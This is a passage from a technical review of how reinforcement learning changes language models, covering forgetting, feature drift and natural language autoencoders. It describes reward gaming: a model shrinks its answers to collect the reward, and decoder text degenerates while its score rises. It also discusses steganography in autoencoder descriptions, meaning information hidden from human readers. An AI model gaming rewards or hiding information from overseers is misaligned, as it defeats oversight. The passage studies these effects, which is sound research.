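KL divergence is less closely related to forgetting in language models than in the digit experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in their language models, and they attribute the rest to noisy measurements. Chen and colleagues tested the relationship on 18 runs combining two small models, three tasks and three training methods. They found a correlation of 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation.

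Their figures suggest that KL divergence is better at distinguishing reinforcement learning from imitation than at ranking similar runs. GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. But between the two kinds of imitation, the one with the larger divergence forgot more in only two of the six.

A developer also could not assume that a divergence limit that worked for one task was safe for another. Training Llama on Countdown with GRPO produced a divergence of 70.6 and no loss on other tasks, while training Qwen on knowledge by imitating its own old answers produced a divergence of only 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points.

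Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, offer a more direct challenge. They taught models new facts from documents using several kinds of fine-tuning, none of which was reinforcement learning, and measured the KL divergence on those documents. The documents came from two collections, KUP (invented news stories) and BioASQ (biomedical texts). The table gives the correlation between this divergence and forgetting on two tests.

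| Model | Documents | Instruction-following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four biomedical correlations are negative, meaning that models which moved further tended to forget less. However, each correlation is based on only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these comes close. The 95% confidence interval for the most negative correlation runs from about −0.94 to +0.47, so the true relationship could be anything from strongly negative to moderately positive.

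These are also not eight independent tests, since the two columns in each row describe the same six models. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting in general, which leaves less variation for KL divergence to predict. Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge the small sample. Their results give reason to doubt that the digit experiment's near-perfect curve holds everywhere, but they cannot establish that the relationship reverses. The 18 runs from Chen and colleagues are better evidence that the relationship is only moderate.

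Padmanabhan and colleagues have stronger evidence about which abilities are at risk. They compared each model with its *base* version, the model before its developer taught it to follow instructions and reason. Ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage to the abilities that had improved most from the base version. Across seven tests, the correlation between improvement and damage was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. For example, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the news stories lowered its instruction-following score from 80.7% to 65.8% and its maths score from 49.9% to 24.5%, but its score on a broad reasoning test fell by less than two points. A developer with limited time for testing might therefore start with the abilities the model learned most recently.

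### Whether learned safety survives later training

After reinforcement learning, a model is often changed again, for instance when a customer fine-tunes it for a particular job. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) tested whether behaviour learned through reinforcement learning survives this. They trained five models for safety with GRPO, then fine-tuned them on school maths problems with gentle and aggressive settings. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the models moved away from their safety-trained versions. At a distance of around 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness had nearly collapsed, although larger models declined less.

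Their remedy is to change the earlier stage of reinforcement learning. Ordinary training maximises the average reward of the current model. Their method, FRPO, considers every policy within a fixed KL distance of the current model and maximises the average reward of the worst one, minus the usual KL penalty. Solving for the worst policy turns the reward term into

−λ · log(average of exp(−r/λ))

For large λ, the formula is roughly the average reward minus the reward's variance divided by 2λ, and it approaches the average as λ grows without limit. A smaller λ gives more weight to the worst answers.

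Suppose one policy always gives answers that score 0.8, while another gives answers that score 1 nine times out of ten and 0 the rest of the time. Ordinary training favours the inconsistent policy because its average is higher, at 0.9. But a later change of 0.3 nats per answer could raise that policy's failures from 10% to 39%, which would cut its average to 0.61. The consistent policy has no low-scoring answers for later training to make more common. With λ at 0.25, the formula gives the consistent policy a score of 0.80 and the inconsistent one 0.54.

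Sabbaghi and colleagues report that FRPO substantially reduced the loss of safety during later fine-tuning. When they trained models on maths and then fine-tuned them on programming, the FRPO models were 22% more accurate at maths than the GRPO models.

The formula takes one score per answer. If that score is a weighted sum of several rewards, the formula protects only the total. Suppose a developer weights safety and helpfulness equally, and a model gives some answers that are safe but useless and others that are useful but unsafe. If all these answers have the same total, the model counts as perfectly consistent, even though later training could make every answer unsafe without changing the total. Developers who want to protect safety would probably need to apply the method to the safety reward separately.

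### Solutions that disappear

A model can score higher on a test while losing some of the ways it used to solve problems. Researchers look for this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the original model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. If each problem gets 100 attempts and counts as solved when any of them succeeds, the original model solves 93% of the problems on average and the trained model 50%.

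Yue and co-authors found this kind of crossover in 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with a correctness reward did better than their originals on a single attempt, but the originals did better when both had many attempts. The researchers argued that training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, and some measurements of internal features are consistent with this.

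Wen and co-authors replied later that year that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes, and that lucky guesses become more likely with hundreds of attempts. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models scored higher than the original models. Another 2025 paper, *ProRL*, reported that a model trained for much longer on a wider range of tasks solved problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

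These replies mostly concern whether training can add abilities, but a developer who wants to preserve a model needs to know how many it removes. *The Invisible Leash* found that trained models could still solve 93–99% of the questions the original could, which suggests that the loss is small but real. How much this matters depends on how people use the model. A user who asks a question once gains from the higher accuracy, while a researcher who samples hundreds of proofs and checks them automatically may no longer get the rare correct ones. Adding a reward for brevity could narrow the model's answers further, as it did in the three-answer example.

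### Admitting ignorance

Accuracy tests also tend to miss when a model becomes less willing to say "I don't know". With a 0-or-1 correctness reward, admitting ignorance gets the same reward as a wrong answer. If a model's four responses to a question are one correct answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know", GRPO assigns an advantage of +1.5 to the correct answer and −0.5 to each of the others. Training therefore discourages admitting ignorance as strongly as it discourages each wrong answer, while a guess has some chance of a reward.

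*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song et al., 2025) tested models on maths problems altered to be unanswerable. Reinforcement learning cut the rate at which models declined to answer by more than 80%. The team then made about a tenth of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded models for recognising them, which restored much of the lost behaviour with little loss of accuracy on ordinary problems. The original drop therefore seems to come more from what the training rewards than from reinforcement learning itself.

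*TruthRL*, another 2025 paper, scores "I don't know" below a correct answer and above a wrong one. With scores of 1, 0 and −1, the advantages in the example become +1.31 for the correct answer, +0.26 for "I don't know" and −0.78 for each error, so training now encourages the honest reply.

Weighted rewards could make a model either more or less willing to admit ignorance. With half the maths assistant's weight on accuracy, a short, well-formatted "I don't know" earns as much as a correct answer that is long and badly formatted. If the developer gives the brevity and format rewards only for correct answers, "I don't know" earns nothing again. That change protected accuracy in the length experiments, but it could make a model less willing to say that it doesn't know.

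### Rewarding reasoning that affects the decision

Before-and-after tests with several rewards are rarer. Han's safety experiments, described earlier, included a test of general ability. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) instead tested whether an additional reward would preserve or strengthen the connection between a model's written reasoning and its decision. They gave Qwen3-8B part of a group conversation and asked it to reason about whether an assistant should speak then, and to decide. The correct decision was usually to stay silent.

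They compared GRPO training on two rewards. One was 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise. The other added a bonus if the reasoning seemed to matter:

reward = correct · (1 + 0.3 · dependence)

Dependence is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changes the decision and 0 otherwise. The bonus multiplies the reward for correctness, so the combined reward is conditional rather than a weighted sum.

For the final evaluation, Mendi and Bent used a more careful measure, the *dependence gap*. Cutting the original model's reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, and replacing all of the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference, +0.126, is the original model's dependence gap. It estimates how much the content of the first half of the reasoning influences the decision. The table shows the gap in three training runs for each reward. It also shows the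 first run's macro-F1, a measure of decision quality that counts speaking and staying silent equally.

| Training | Dependence gap | Average gap | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.126 | | 0.536 |
| Accuracy reward | +0.046, −0.070, +0.110 | +0.029 | 0.520 |
| Accuracy reward with bonus | +0.080, +0.110, +0.063 | +0.084 | 0.500 |

The average gaps under the two rewards differ by 0.056, about the same as the standard error of that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. Mendi and Bent treat the two rewards as indistinguishable. In the first runs, the gap was 0.046 without the bonus and 0.080 with it, but the gap varies so much across runs with the accuracy reward that it is negative in one of them. Each gap was statistically significant within its own run, which means only that the result would probably hold for other conversations given to the same trained model. It does not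 show that another training run with the same reward would give a similar result.

All six trained models had a smaller gap than the original, so training may have weakened the connection whichever reward they used. However, the comparison relies on a single measurement of the original, which is subject to sampling error. The differences in macro-F1 are equally uncertain. A variant of the bonus, which compared the full reasoning with no reasoning, scored 0.549.

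The bonus may have failed because of how the software measured the model's dependence on its reasoning. During training, the software only cut the reasoning short, without the comparison with filler. Much of the resulting change in decisions comes from disrupting the model's usual format, so a model could earn the bonus by relying on having some reasoning present, regardless of its content.

The model may also have learned very little from either reward. In the original set-up, all the answers within a group earned the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups, so GRPO could learn nothing from those groups. A longer run with more varied answers reduced this to about 3 in 16, but its scores levelled off in the same range. When training has so little effect, the model's resemblance to the original is weak evidence that several rewards preserve behaviour. Mendi and Bent also did not test tasks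 outside the conversations, so their results cannot show whether the additional reward caused forgetting.

Macro-F1 changed by only 0.016, but the reported error rates imply that the model trained for accuracy spoke more often, at 142 of the 400 moments in the test, compared with 100 for the original model. It missed fewer good opportunities to speak, 15 instead of 22, but interrupted wrongly 119 times instead of 84. People in those conversations would probably notice the 35 extra interruptions. This is a single run, so the accuracy reward may not always have this effect.

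## Measurements of weights and features before and after training

Researchers can also look for changes inside the model, by comparing every parameter, or every feature an SAE can find, before and after training.

### How many parameters change

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and there are often billions of them. They are unrelated to the weights on rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee et al., 2025) reported that reinforcement learning changed only about 5 to 30% of a model's parameters.

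Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the count on a range of published models in *The Path Not Taken*. The table shows some of their results and lists supervised fine-tuning as imitation.

| Starting model | Training | Data | Parameters unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Imitation | Maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO | Maths | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Imitation | Maths and code | 0.6% |
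| The resulting 8B model | GRPO | Maths and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | Maths | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | GRPO | Maths | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | GRPO | Code | 45.5%, 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | GRPO | Mixed tasks | 38.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two 14-billion-parameter models, which started from the same original model and reached similar maths scores. Imitation changed 81% of the parameters, while reinforcement learning changed 32%. Across all the models, reinforcement learning changed between 8% and 64% of the parameters, with the highest figure well above the earlier estimate.

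The model trained on mixed tasks, including maths, code, logic puzzles and instruction-following, is the comparison's closest example of training on several objectives. More of its parameters changed than in the models trained on maths or code alone. But it also trained for unusually long, and the number of changed parameters grows as training continues. Zhu and colleagues sort the models by training data, not by reward, so their figures can't show whether adding rewards changes more parameters.

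### How much of the sparsity is rounding

Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size, from about 0.00006 near 0.01 to about 0.004 near 0.5. If training adds 0.001 to a parameter of 0.5, the result rounds back to 0.5, but adding the same amount to a parameter of 0.01 changes the stored value. A parameter that counts as unchanged may therefore have received an update too small to change its stored value.

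Zhu and colleagues tested this by raising the learning rate, which makes each update larger, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who observed that the sparsity mostly vanishes when the software stores parameters in a more precise format. So reinforcement learning probably changes most parameters, but many of them only very slightly.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding exaggerates a real pattern but doesn't create it, since the training software they examined already accumulates gradients in a more precise format. The locations of the changes are better evidence for the pattern. They found a real but moderate overlap among five models that developers had trained from DeepSeek-R1-1.5B with different recipes and data. In one middle layer, the parameters that changed in both models of an average pair made up 55 to 60% of those that changed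 in either, compared with 37 to 47% if the changes had fallen at random. The changes also formed visible stripes along the rows and columns of the parameter matrices.

### Which parameters change

A matrix of parameters amplifies some directions in its input much more than others. When Zhu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the most strongly amplified directions had hardly moved, whereas imitation rotated them considerably more. Under reinforcement learning, the individual parameters that contribute most to those directions changed less often than expected by chance, and parameters close to zero changed more often. Rounding explains part of this difference, because a change small enough to be rounded away in a large parameter can still alter a small one.

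They propose that each update in reinforcement learning keeps the policy close to the previous one, and that the structure of the original model then steers these small updates away from its strongest directions. To test this, they rotated or reordered the parameters in two layers of a model without changing its outputs, then trained it. The overlap with another run fell to chance level in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere. This suggests that the original model's structure determines where the changes fall, although moving parameters to new positions could itself reduce the overlap.

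The same pattern appeared in models trained with DPO and SimPO, which learn from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. This is some evidence against the idea that the pattern depends on learning from the model's own latest answers. Such learning seemed to matter most for forgetting in the tests by Chen and colleagues, so the pattern and forgetting may have different causes.

### Why a few changed parameters can matter

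These percentages measure how many of a model's parameters changed, not how much its behaviour changed. In the 30-billion-parameter model, 92% of the parameters stayed the same, but about 2.5 billion changed. Small changes can also add up. For example, 1,000 parameters might feed into the score for one possible next word, each with an input of 1. If training raises every parameter by 0.001, the score rises by 1, which multiplies the odds of that word by about 2.7.

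The number of parameters that change also depends on how the developer trains the model. A 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab found that training a small add-on to each matrix can match reinforcement learning that trains all the parameters. In the smallest version, the add-on for a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns contains 4,096 numbers. Once the developer merges it into the model, it can change all 4.2 million numbers in the matrix. Two models could therefore improve equally on the task even if training left most of one model's parameters unchanged and changed almost all of the other's.

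Zhu and colleagues also restricted training to about 70% of a model's parameters, those that were small or lay outside the strongest directions. The model's outputs still moved away from the original's, with KL divergence growing almost as it did in an unrestricted run, and its final accuracy was similar. In the digit experiment described earlier, too, distances between parameters predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did. The number of unchanged parameters is therefore a poor measure of what training preserved.

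### One set of features for every checkpoint

Features are closer to behaviour than individual parameters, but they are harder to compare across versions of a model. If researchers train a separate SAE on each version, the SAEs number their features differently and may divide up the activations in different ways. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid this with a method called Fixed-SAE Track. They:

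1. saved 13 versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from the original to step 600 of GRPO training on maths;
2. pooled activations from all 13 versions and trained a single SAE on them, with 12,288 features, of which 32 are active at a time;
3. froze the SAE and used it to read every version;
4. subtracted each feature's average strength in the original from its average strength in the final model.

They call this difference the feature's drift. Because the SAE is the same throughout, feature 4974 means the same direction at every step.

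The training used a single reward, worth 1 if the answer was correct and inside the required tags or box, and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore depends on both correctness and format, but it isn't a weighted sum of the two.

Only about ten features drifted substantially, and their drift grew gradually over training. Drift was larger in late layers, where the largest in any feature was 0.060 at layer 27, next to the output, compared with 0.013 at layer 6. Changes in earlier layers carry through to later ones, so this pattern doesn't show that training mainly altered the late layers.

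Du and colleagues checked which words and symbols most activated the drifting features. The features that grew stronger marked arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Those that grew weaker marked connecting phrases and the things and units in a problem. Du and colleagues conclude that training mostly changed how the model lays out its reasoning. This fits most of these features, but one of the largest increases was in the feature for arithmetic operators, which could also reflect more calculation.

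Two of their other measurements make the change look less contained. The overlap between the features active in the original model and those active in the final model fell to 0.72, where 1 would mean identical sets. The SAE also explained only 48% of the variance in the original model's activations, and 46% by the end of training. These features therefore could not describe over half of the variation in the activations, and training may have changed that part too.

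Which features appear to strengthen also depends partly on the SAE. When Du and colleagues trained several sparse types of SAE on the same activations, the directions that strengthened most had an average similarity of about 0.30 between types, compared with 0.05 for random directions and 1 for a perfect match. Layout features strengthened across the different types, but the individual features differed.

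### Separate traces of format and correctness

Du and colleagues tested whether the strengthened features caused the change in behaviour by *steering* the original model, which means adding the features' directions to its activations as it wrote its answers. They scored the answers in three ways. Strict accuracy requires a correct answer in the required format, as the training reward did. Lenient accuracy ignores the format. The last column gives the share of answers in the required format, correct or not.

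| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original, steering strength 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Original, steering strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Original, steering strength 15 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Original, steering strength 20 | 0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

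Reinforcement learning more than tripled the model's accuracy on the measure used in training but raised it by about three points on the lenient measure. In one of the paper's examples, the original model correctly computes the answer, 7, but scores zero because it doesn't put the answer in tags. The trained model does essentially the same arithmetic and adds the tags.

Steering at a strength of 10 reproduced the whole strict gain without any training. The abstract says that steering recovered around 80% of the gain, but these figures give slightly more than 100%. The percentages imply that the test had only 120 problems, so the steered and trained models differed by only a few problems. The strength of 10 was also the best of the four tried on this test, so its result is probably slightly inflated.

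Du and colleagues identified a set of features that seemed to support arithmetic. Removing their contribution from the trained model's activations lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths test, from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of format features changed it by less than a point. Strengthening the arithmetic features in the original model raised accuracy by only about 6 points, whereas reinforcement learning raised it by roughly 34 points in the same comparison. The arithmetic features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the original. Strengthening features by a constant amount was enough to produce the format, but sustained reasoning seems to need changes that this method cannot supply.

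The two also developed at different speeds. About 86% of the total feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, and most of it involved format. This fits the earlier finding that models learn easy rewards first, though in the tool-calling run by He and colleagues, the model learned format second.

Longer training did improve reasoning. Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps without decaying the learning rate, and lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the original model in the same evaluation. The share of answers in the required format rose from 10.8% to 98.3%. If this test also had 120 problems, the gain in lenient accuracy is 13 problems, which is encouraging but may be partly due to chance.

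The original model may already have been capable of much of what training added. In a related model, Du and colleagues found 29 problems that the trained version got right but the original got wrong with its most likely answer. The original solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Showing the original a few worked examples raised its GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the trained model's 76.0%. Training helped more than examples on MATH-500, a harder test, where the trained model reached 61.4% and the original with examples reached only 45.2%.

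After heavy training, one model's answers to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, because it had learned that it could still collect the reward by giving only a bare answer in tags. On problems from other maths tests, it still wrote solutions of normal length. A developer who measured drift only on the training problems would have greatly overestimated how much this model had changed, whereas in the Welsh example the same kind of measurement missed the damage.

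Some of the weakened features were also not worth keeping. In a maths model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, they marked garbled characters, stray Chinese text and leaked code. A count of weakened features would include these with the rest.

### A feature for calling tools

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to call software tools. They used a *crosscoder*, an SAE trained on two models at once that gives each feature one direction in each model. Their version reserves some features for the original model alone and some for the fine-tuned model alone. The paper doesn't specify whether the fine-tuning used one reward or several.

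One of the features reserved for the trained model was active on the markers that surround a tool call. Amplifying it 32-fold in the trained model raised the share of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. However, a call counted as correct if it named any tool listed in the prompt, even one the user didn't need, which weakens the evidence that this feature is a very compact trace of reinforcement learning. In the paper's main example, the prompt lists seven tools but contains no clear request. The unsteered model asks what the user wants. The steered model makes up a request to split a list of numbers and calls the matching tool, which is scored as an improvement.

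The crosscoder's design may also partly explain the single-feature result. When Shportko and colleagues used an ordinary crosscoder with no reserved features, they had to amplify 33 features to reach the best result, a gain of 70 points. Amplifying only one gave 47.5. They chose the best result from many combinations of features and strengths and did not repeat it on new prompts, so the true effects are probably smaller.

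A more serious problem is that the crosscoder changed the behaviour it was meant to describe. Shportko and colleagues trained 48 crosscoders and, for each, replaced the trained model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction. An accurate reconstruction should leave the model's behaviour unchanged, but the share of correct tool calls rose with all 48, from 19% to an average of 50%. Crosscoders with smaller reconstruction errors did not change this share noticeably less. The researchers suggest that the crosscoder discards noise and keeps the features that matter for tool use, but even then its reconstruction would not be a faithful account of the original activations.

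Passing the original model's activations through the crosscoders had a smaller effect. The original model then named a listed tool in 6.8% of its answers, up from none, but never used the required format. Shportko and colleagues take this to mean that the two models share part of the mechanism for choosing tools, while the format is specific to the trained model. This resembles the split Du and colleagues found. However, half of the text used to train the crosscoders came from the tool-use data, so the crosscoders may have supplied some of the knowledge.

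### Whether the old SAE still works

Neither of these studies tests whether an SAE fitted to the original model still works on that model after fine-tuning. Fixed-SAE Track trains its SAE on activations from every version of the model, including the final one, and a crosscoder also learns from both models. A company that has spent months labelling an SAE's features would want to know whether it has to start again after each round of training. The same question applies to decoders that answer in words.

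Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *SAEPO*. They trained an SAE on Qwen3-1.7B-Base using general web text, froze the SAE and trained the model by reinforcement learning. They then gave the original and trained models the same maths and code texts, so any difference in the activations came from the model rather than the text. They compared each activation with the SAE's reconstruction using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. They also counted how many of the original model's 1,000 most frequently active features remained in the top 1,000 after training. GSPO in the table is a relative of GRPO that limits updates using the probability of the whole answer.

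| Text | Model | Reconstruction similarity | Top 1,000 features retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Original | 0.957 | |
| | After GRPO | 0.932 | 94.3% |
| | After GSPO | 0.940 | 94.8% |
| Code | Original | 0.952 | |
| | After GRPO | 0.945 | 96.6% |
| | After GSPO | 0.949 | 97.1% |

The old SAE still worked to a large extent, but the drop in similarity on maths is somewhat bigger than it looks. If the cosine similarity is c, the reconstruction misses about 1 − c² of the activation's squared length. This share rose from 8% to 13% after GRPO, an increase of more than half. Cosine similarity can also make a reconstruction look better than the fraction of variance explained would, because reproducing whatever all the activations have in common raises the similarity.

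The test used more than one reward, which is unusual for this kind of measurement. In the maths runs, a correct answer earned 1 point and putting the answer in a box earned another 0.1, so the weighting was very unequal. The training also included a KL penalty with β = 0.02. A model trained without the penalty, on rewards that compete more evenly, might drift further from what its SAE can represent.

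The SAE also took part in the training. Zhao and colleagues designed their method, SAEPO, to work out which words in an answer deserve credit. It gives each token a score s, which is higher if the token's SAE features resemble those in correct answers to the same problem more than those in incorrect ones. The token's advantage is then

A = (advantage of the whole answer) + 2s

where the software first rescales s to a standard size. Training therefore rewarded the model partly for what the SAE saw in it. This may have helped to keep the activations readable, or it may have distorted them. Zhao and colleagues did not run the stability test on a model trained with ordinary GRPO, which would be the more useful result for most developers.

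A feature can also change its meaning while staying in the top 1,000. If a feature labelled "angles" became active on lengths instead of angles, but just as often, the overlap would be the same. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether each feature is still active on the same words, or whether steering with it still has the same effect.

All the detailed feature measurements come from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and nearly all from mathematics or tool use. Du and colleagues found similar layout features growing stronger in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their tests of whether the features caused the behaviour were inconclusive at those sizes. The training runs were also short. Zhao and colleagues trained for 250 steps, while ProRL's model, which had fewer unchanged parameters than most, was trained for over 3,000.

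The most frequent features are the least likely to reveal a loss limited to an uncommon topic. The SAE in the stability test has 65,536 features, so the top 1,000 are about 1.5% of them, and on maths and code they will mostly concern numbers, symbols and ordinary grammar. A feature for drug doses or for Welsh would hardly be active on such text, so training could weaken it or change its direction without affecting the overlap. Checking those features would require texts about drug doses and texts in Welsh.

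## Feature decoders trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can change the model that a feature decoder reads, as in the test of the frozen SAE, or it can train the decoder itself. The decoders trained this way are language models that describe a *target model*'s activations in English. Each starts as a copy of a language model, and training should preserve that model's readable prose and keep the decoder's descriptions accurate. Readers will notice if the prose gets worse, but they may miss a loss of accuracy because the descriptions can still be well written.

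Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the main example, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They built NLAs for three Claude models and several open models.

### How the training works

An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the target model. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The *reconstructor* keeps only the target's layers up to the one under study. It reads the passages and tries to produce the original activation. Training has three steps:

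1. **Warm start.** The team cuts pieces of text at random points and records the target's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each piece and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries when given the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations when given the summaries.
2. **Verbalizer update.** The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation h, and each description z earns the reward r = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖², where ĥ(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reward is highest when the reconstruction is exact. For the open models, the team then applied GRPO.
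3. **Reconstructor update.** Given the same descriptions, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring its output closer to h.

The last two steps run side by side on every batch but need different methods. The reconstructor outputs a vector, so ordinary gradients are enough to train it. The verbalizer outputs text, and although a small change in its parameters changes the probability of each word, gradients can't pass from the error back through the words.

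The reconstructor is held fixed when computing the verbalizer's reward within each step, but it changes before the next step. The verbalizer therefore has no fixed optimum like the one in the theory of KL penalties. The best description of an activation depends on what the reconstructor has learned to decode so far.

The team also added a KL penalty. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain that it measures distance from the verbalizer as it stood after the warm start. The verbalizer therefore maximises

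average r − β · KL(verbalizer ‖ warm-started verbalizer)

This single reward with a penalty also works as a weighted sum of two objectives, accurate reconstruction and closeness to the starting style. Neither objective measures whether a description is true. Suppose one description says that a user is asking about trademarks, another says copyright, and both lead to equally good reconstructions. If the reconstructor were held fixed, the optimal verbalizer would give the two descriptions the same relative odds as the warm-started verbalizer did, whichever was true.

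### Better reconstruction, worse prose

After the warm start, the NLAs typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps added roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

The descriptions also became more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they knew roughly what an activation should contain, and checked whether the descriptions revealed it. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

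Reinforcement learning may have taught the verbalizer little about reading activations in general. The team fine-tuned versions of it from four points in training to answer questions about activations. Later versions weren't consistently better at this, and the one from the end of the warm start sometimes beat those trained with reinforcement learning.

The prose got steadily worse even with the KL penalty, as we would expect when nothing in the reward measures writing quality. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction score (FVE) kept rising, so a developer who watched only that score would have thought training was going well.

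A related worry is *steganography*, in which the two parts pass information through wording that means something different to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for it by rewriting the descriptions and measuring how much FVE fell. Paraphrasing them, reordering their passages and translating them into French each caused small losses, which did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting them to two or three sentences caused much larger losses, but these edits also remove information. The team found little evidence of steganography, though they think enough further training would probably produce it.

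The form of the reward also affected the prose. The team took the logarithm of the reconstruction error, originally because Gemma produces a few extremely large activations. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower and scores on one test were slightly lower, but writing quality and coherence were substantially higher at the same FVE.

A possible explanation is that the logarithm gives reconstruction more influence relative to the KL penalty as training goes on, which is when the prose gets worse. Without the logarithm, raising FVE from 0.7 to 0.8 adds as much reward as raising it from 0.3 to 0.4. With the logarithm, the first increase adds 0.41 and the second adds 0.15. This explanation wouldn't apply to runs that divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, as ordinary GRPO does, because the division removes most of the difference.

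This evidence covers only training with one reward. It shows that a KL penalty and a good starting point can keep a decoder's prose readable while its reconstruction improves greatly, but not that they keep the prose unchanged.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

The reports about the target are harder to assess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out claims that could be checked against the text the target had read. The descriptions contained false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Most false claims were related to the text. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, an NLA might name a king the passage never mentions.

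Šekrst and Geld argue that the reward does not penalize the verbalizer for such errors. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only needs a description that identifies it, and a false description can do that.

The difference had already appeared in a related project, Chalnev's independently developed *cycle-consistent activation oracles*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe these as a verbalizer and reconstructor with a supervised warm start, reinforcement learning on reconstruction and a KL penalty. Their own method is nearly the same, but they applied it to much larger models and tested it as an auditing tool. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. However, simple linear classifiers applied directly to the activations identified their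 contents better than the descriptions did. Chalnev took the retrieval result mostly as a sign that activations could be reconstructed from the descriptions, not that the descriptions were good.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much individual claims in an NLA's descriptions matter to the reconstruction, using 1,517 specific claims from a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. When another model changed a single claim to a false alternative, the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims, although the descriptions as a whole scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing the content words with blanks cut the score to 0.04, while paraphrasing lowered it only to 0.75. The general meaning therefore accounts for nearly all of the score.

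The 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7 or 8%.

Many details may be missing from the activation. Linear classifiers recovered the gist of a text about three times as well as its specific facts. A truthful verbalizer would leave out what it couldn't read, but it earns no reward for doing so. The reward may even favour a good guess, because a wrong detail can still carry useful information, as when the wrong king's name indicates the right dynasty. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a false but relevant claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one.

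### The lineup test

Denamganaï directly tested whether the reconstructor can distinguish a true description from a false one, using 40 conversations and another published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each conversation, Denamganaï ran the verbalizer's description and up to eight alternatives through the reconstructor and checked which reconstruction was closest to the real activation.

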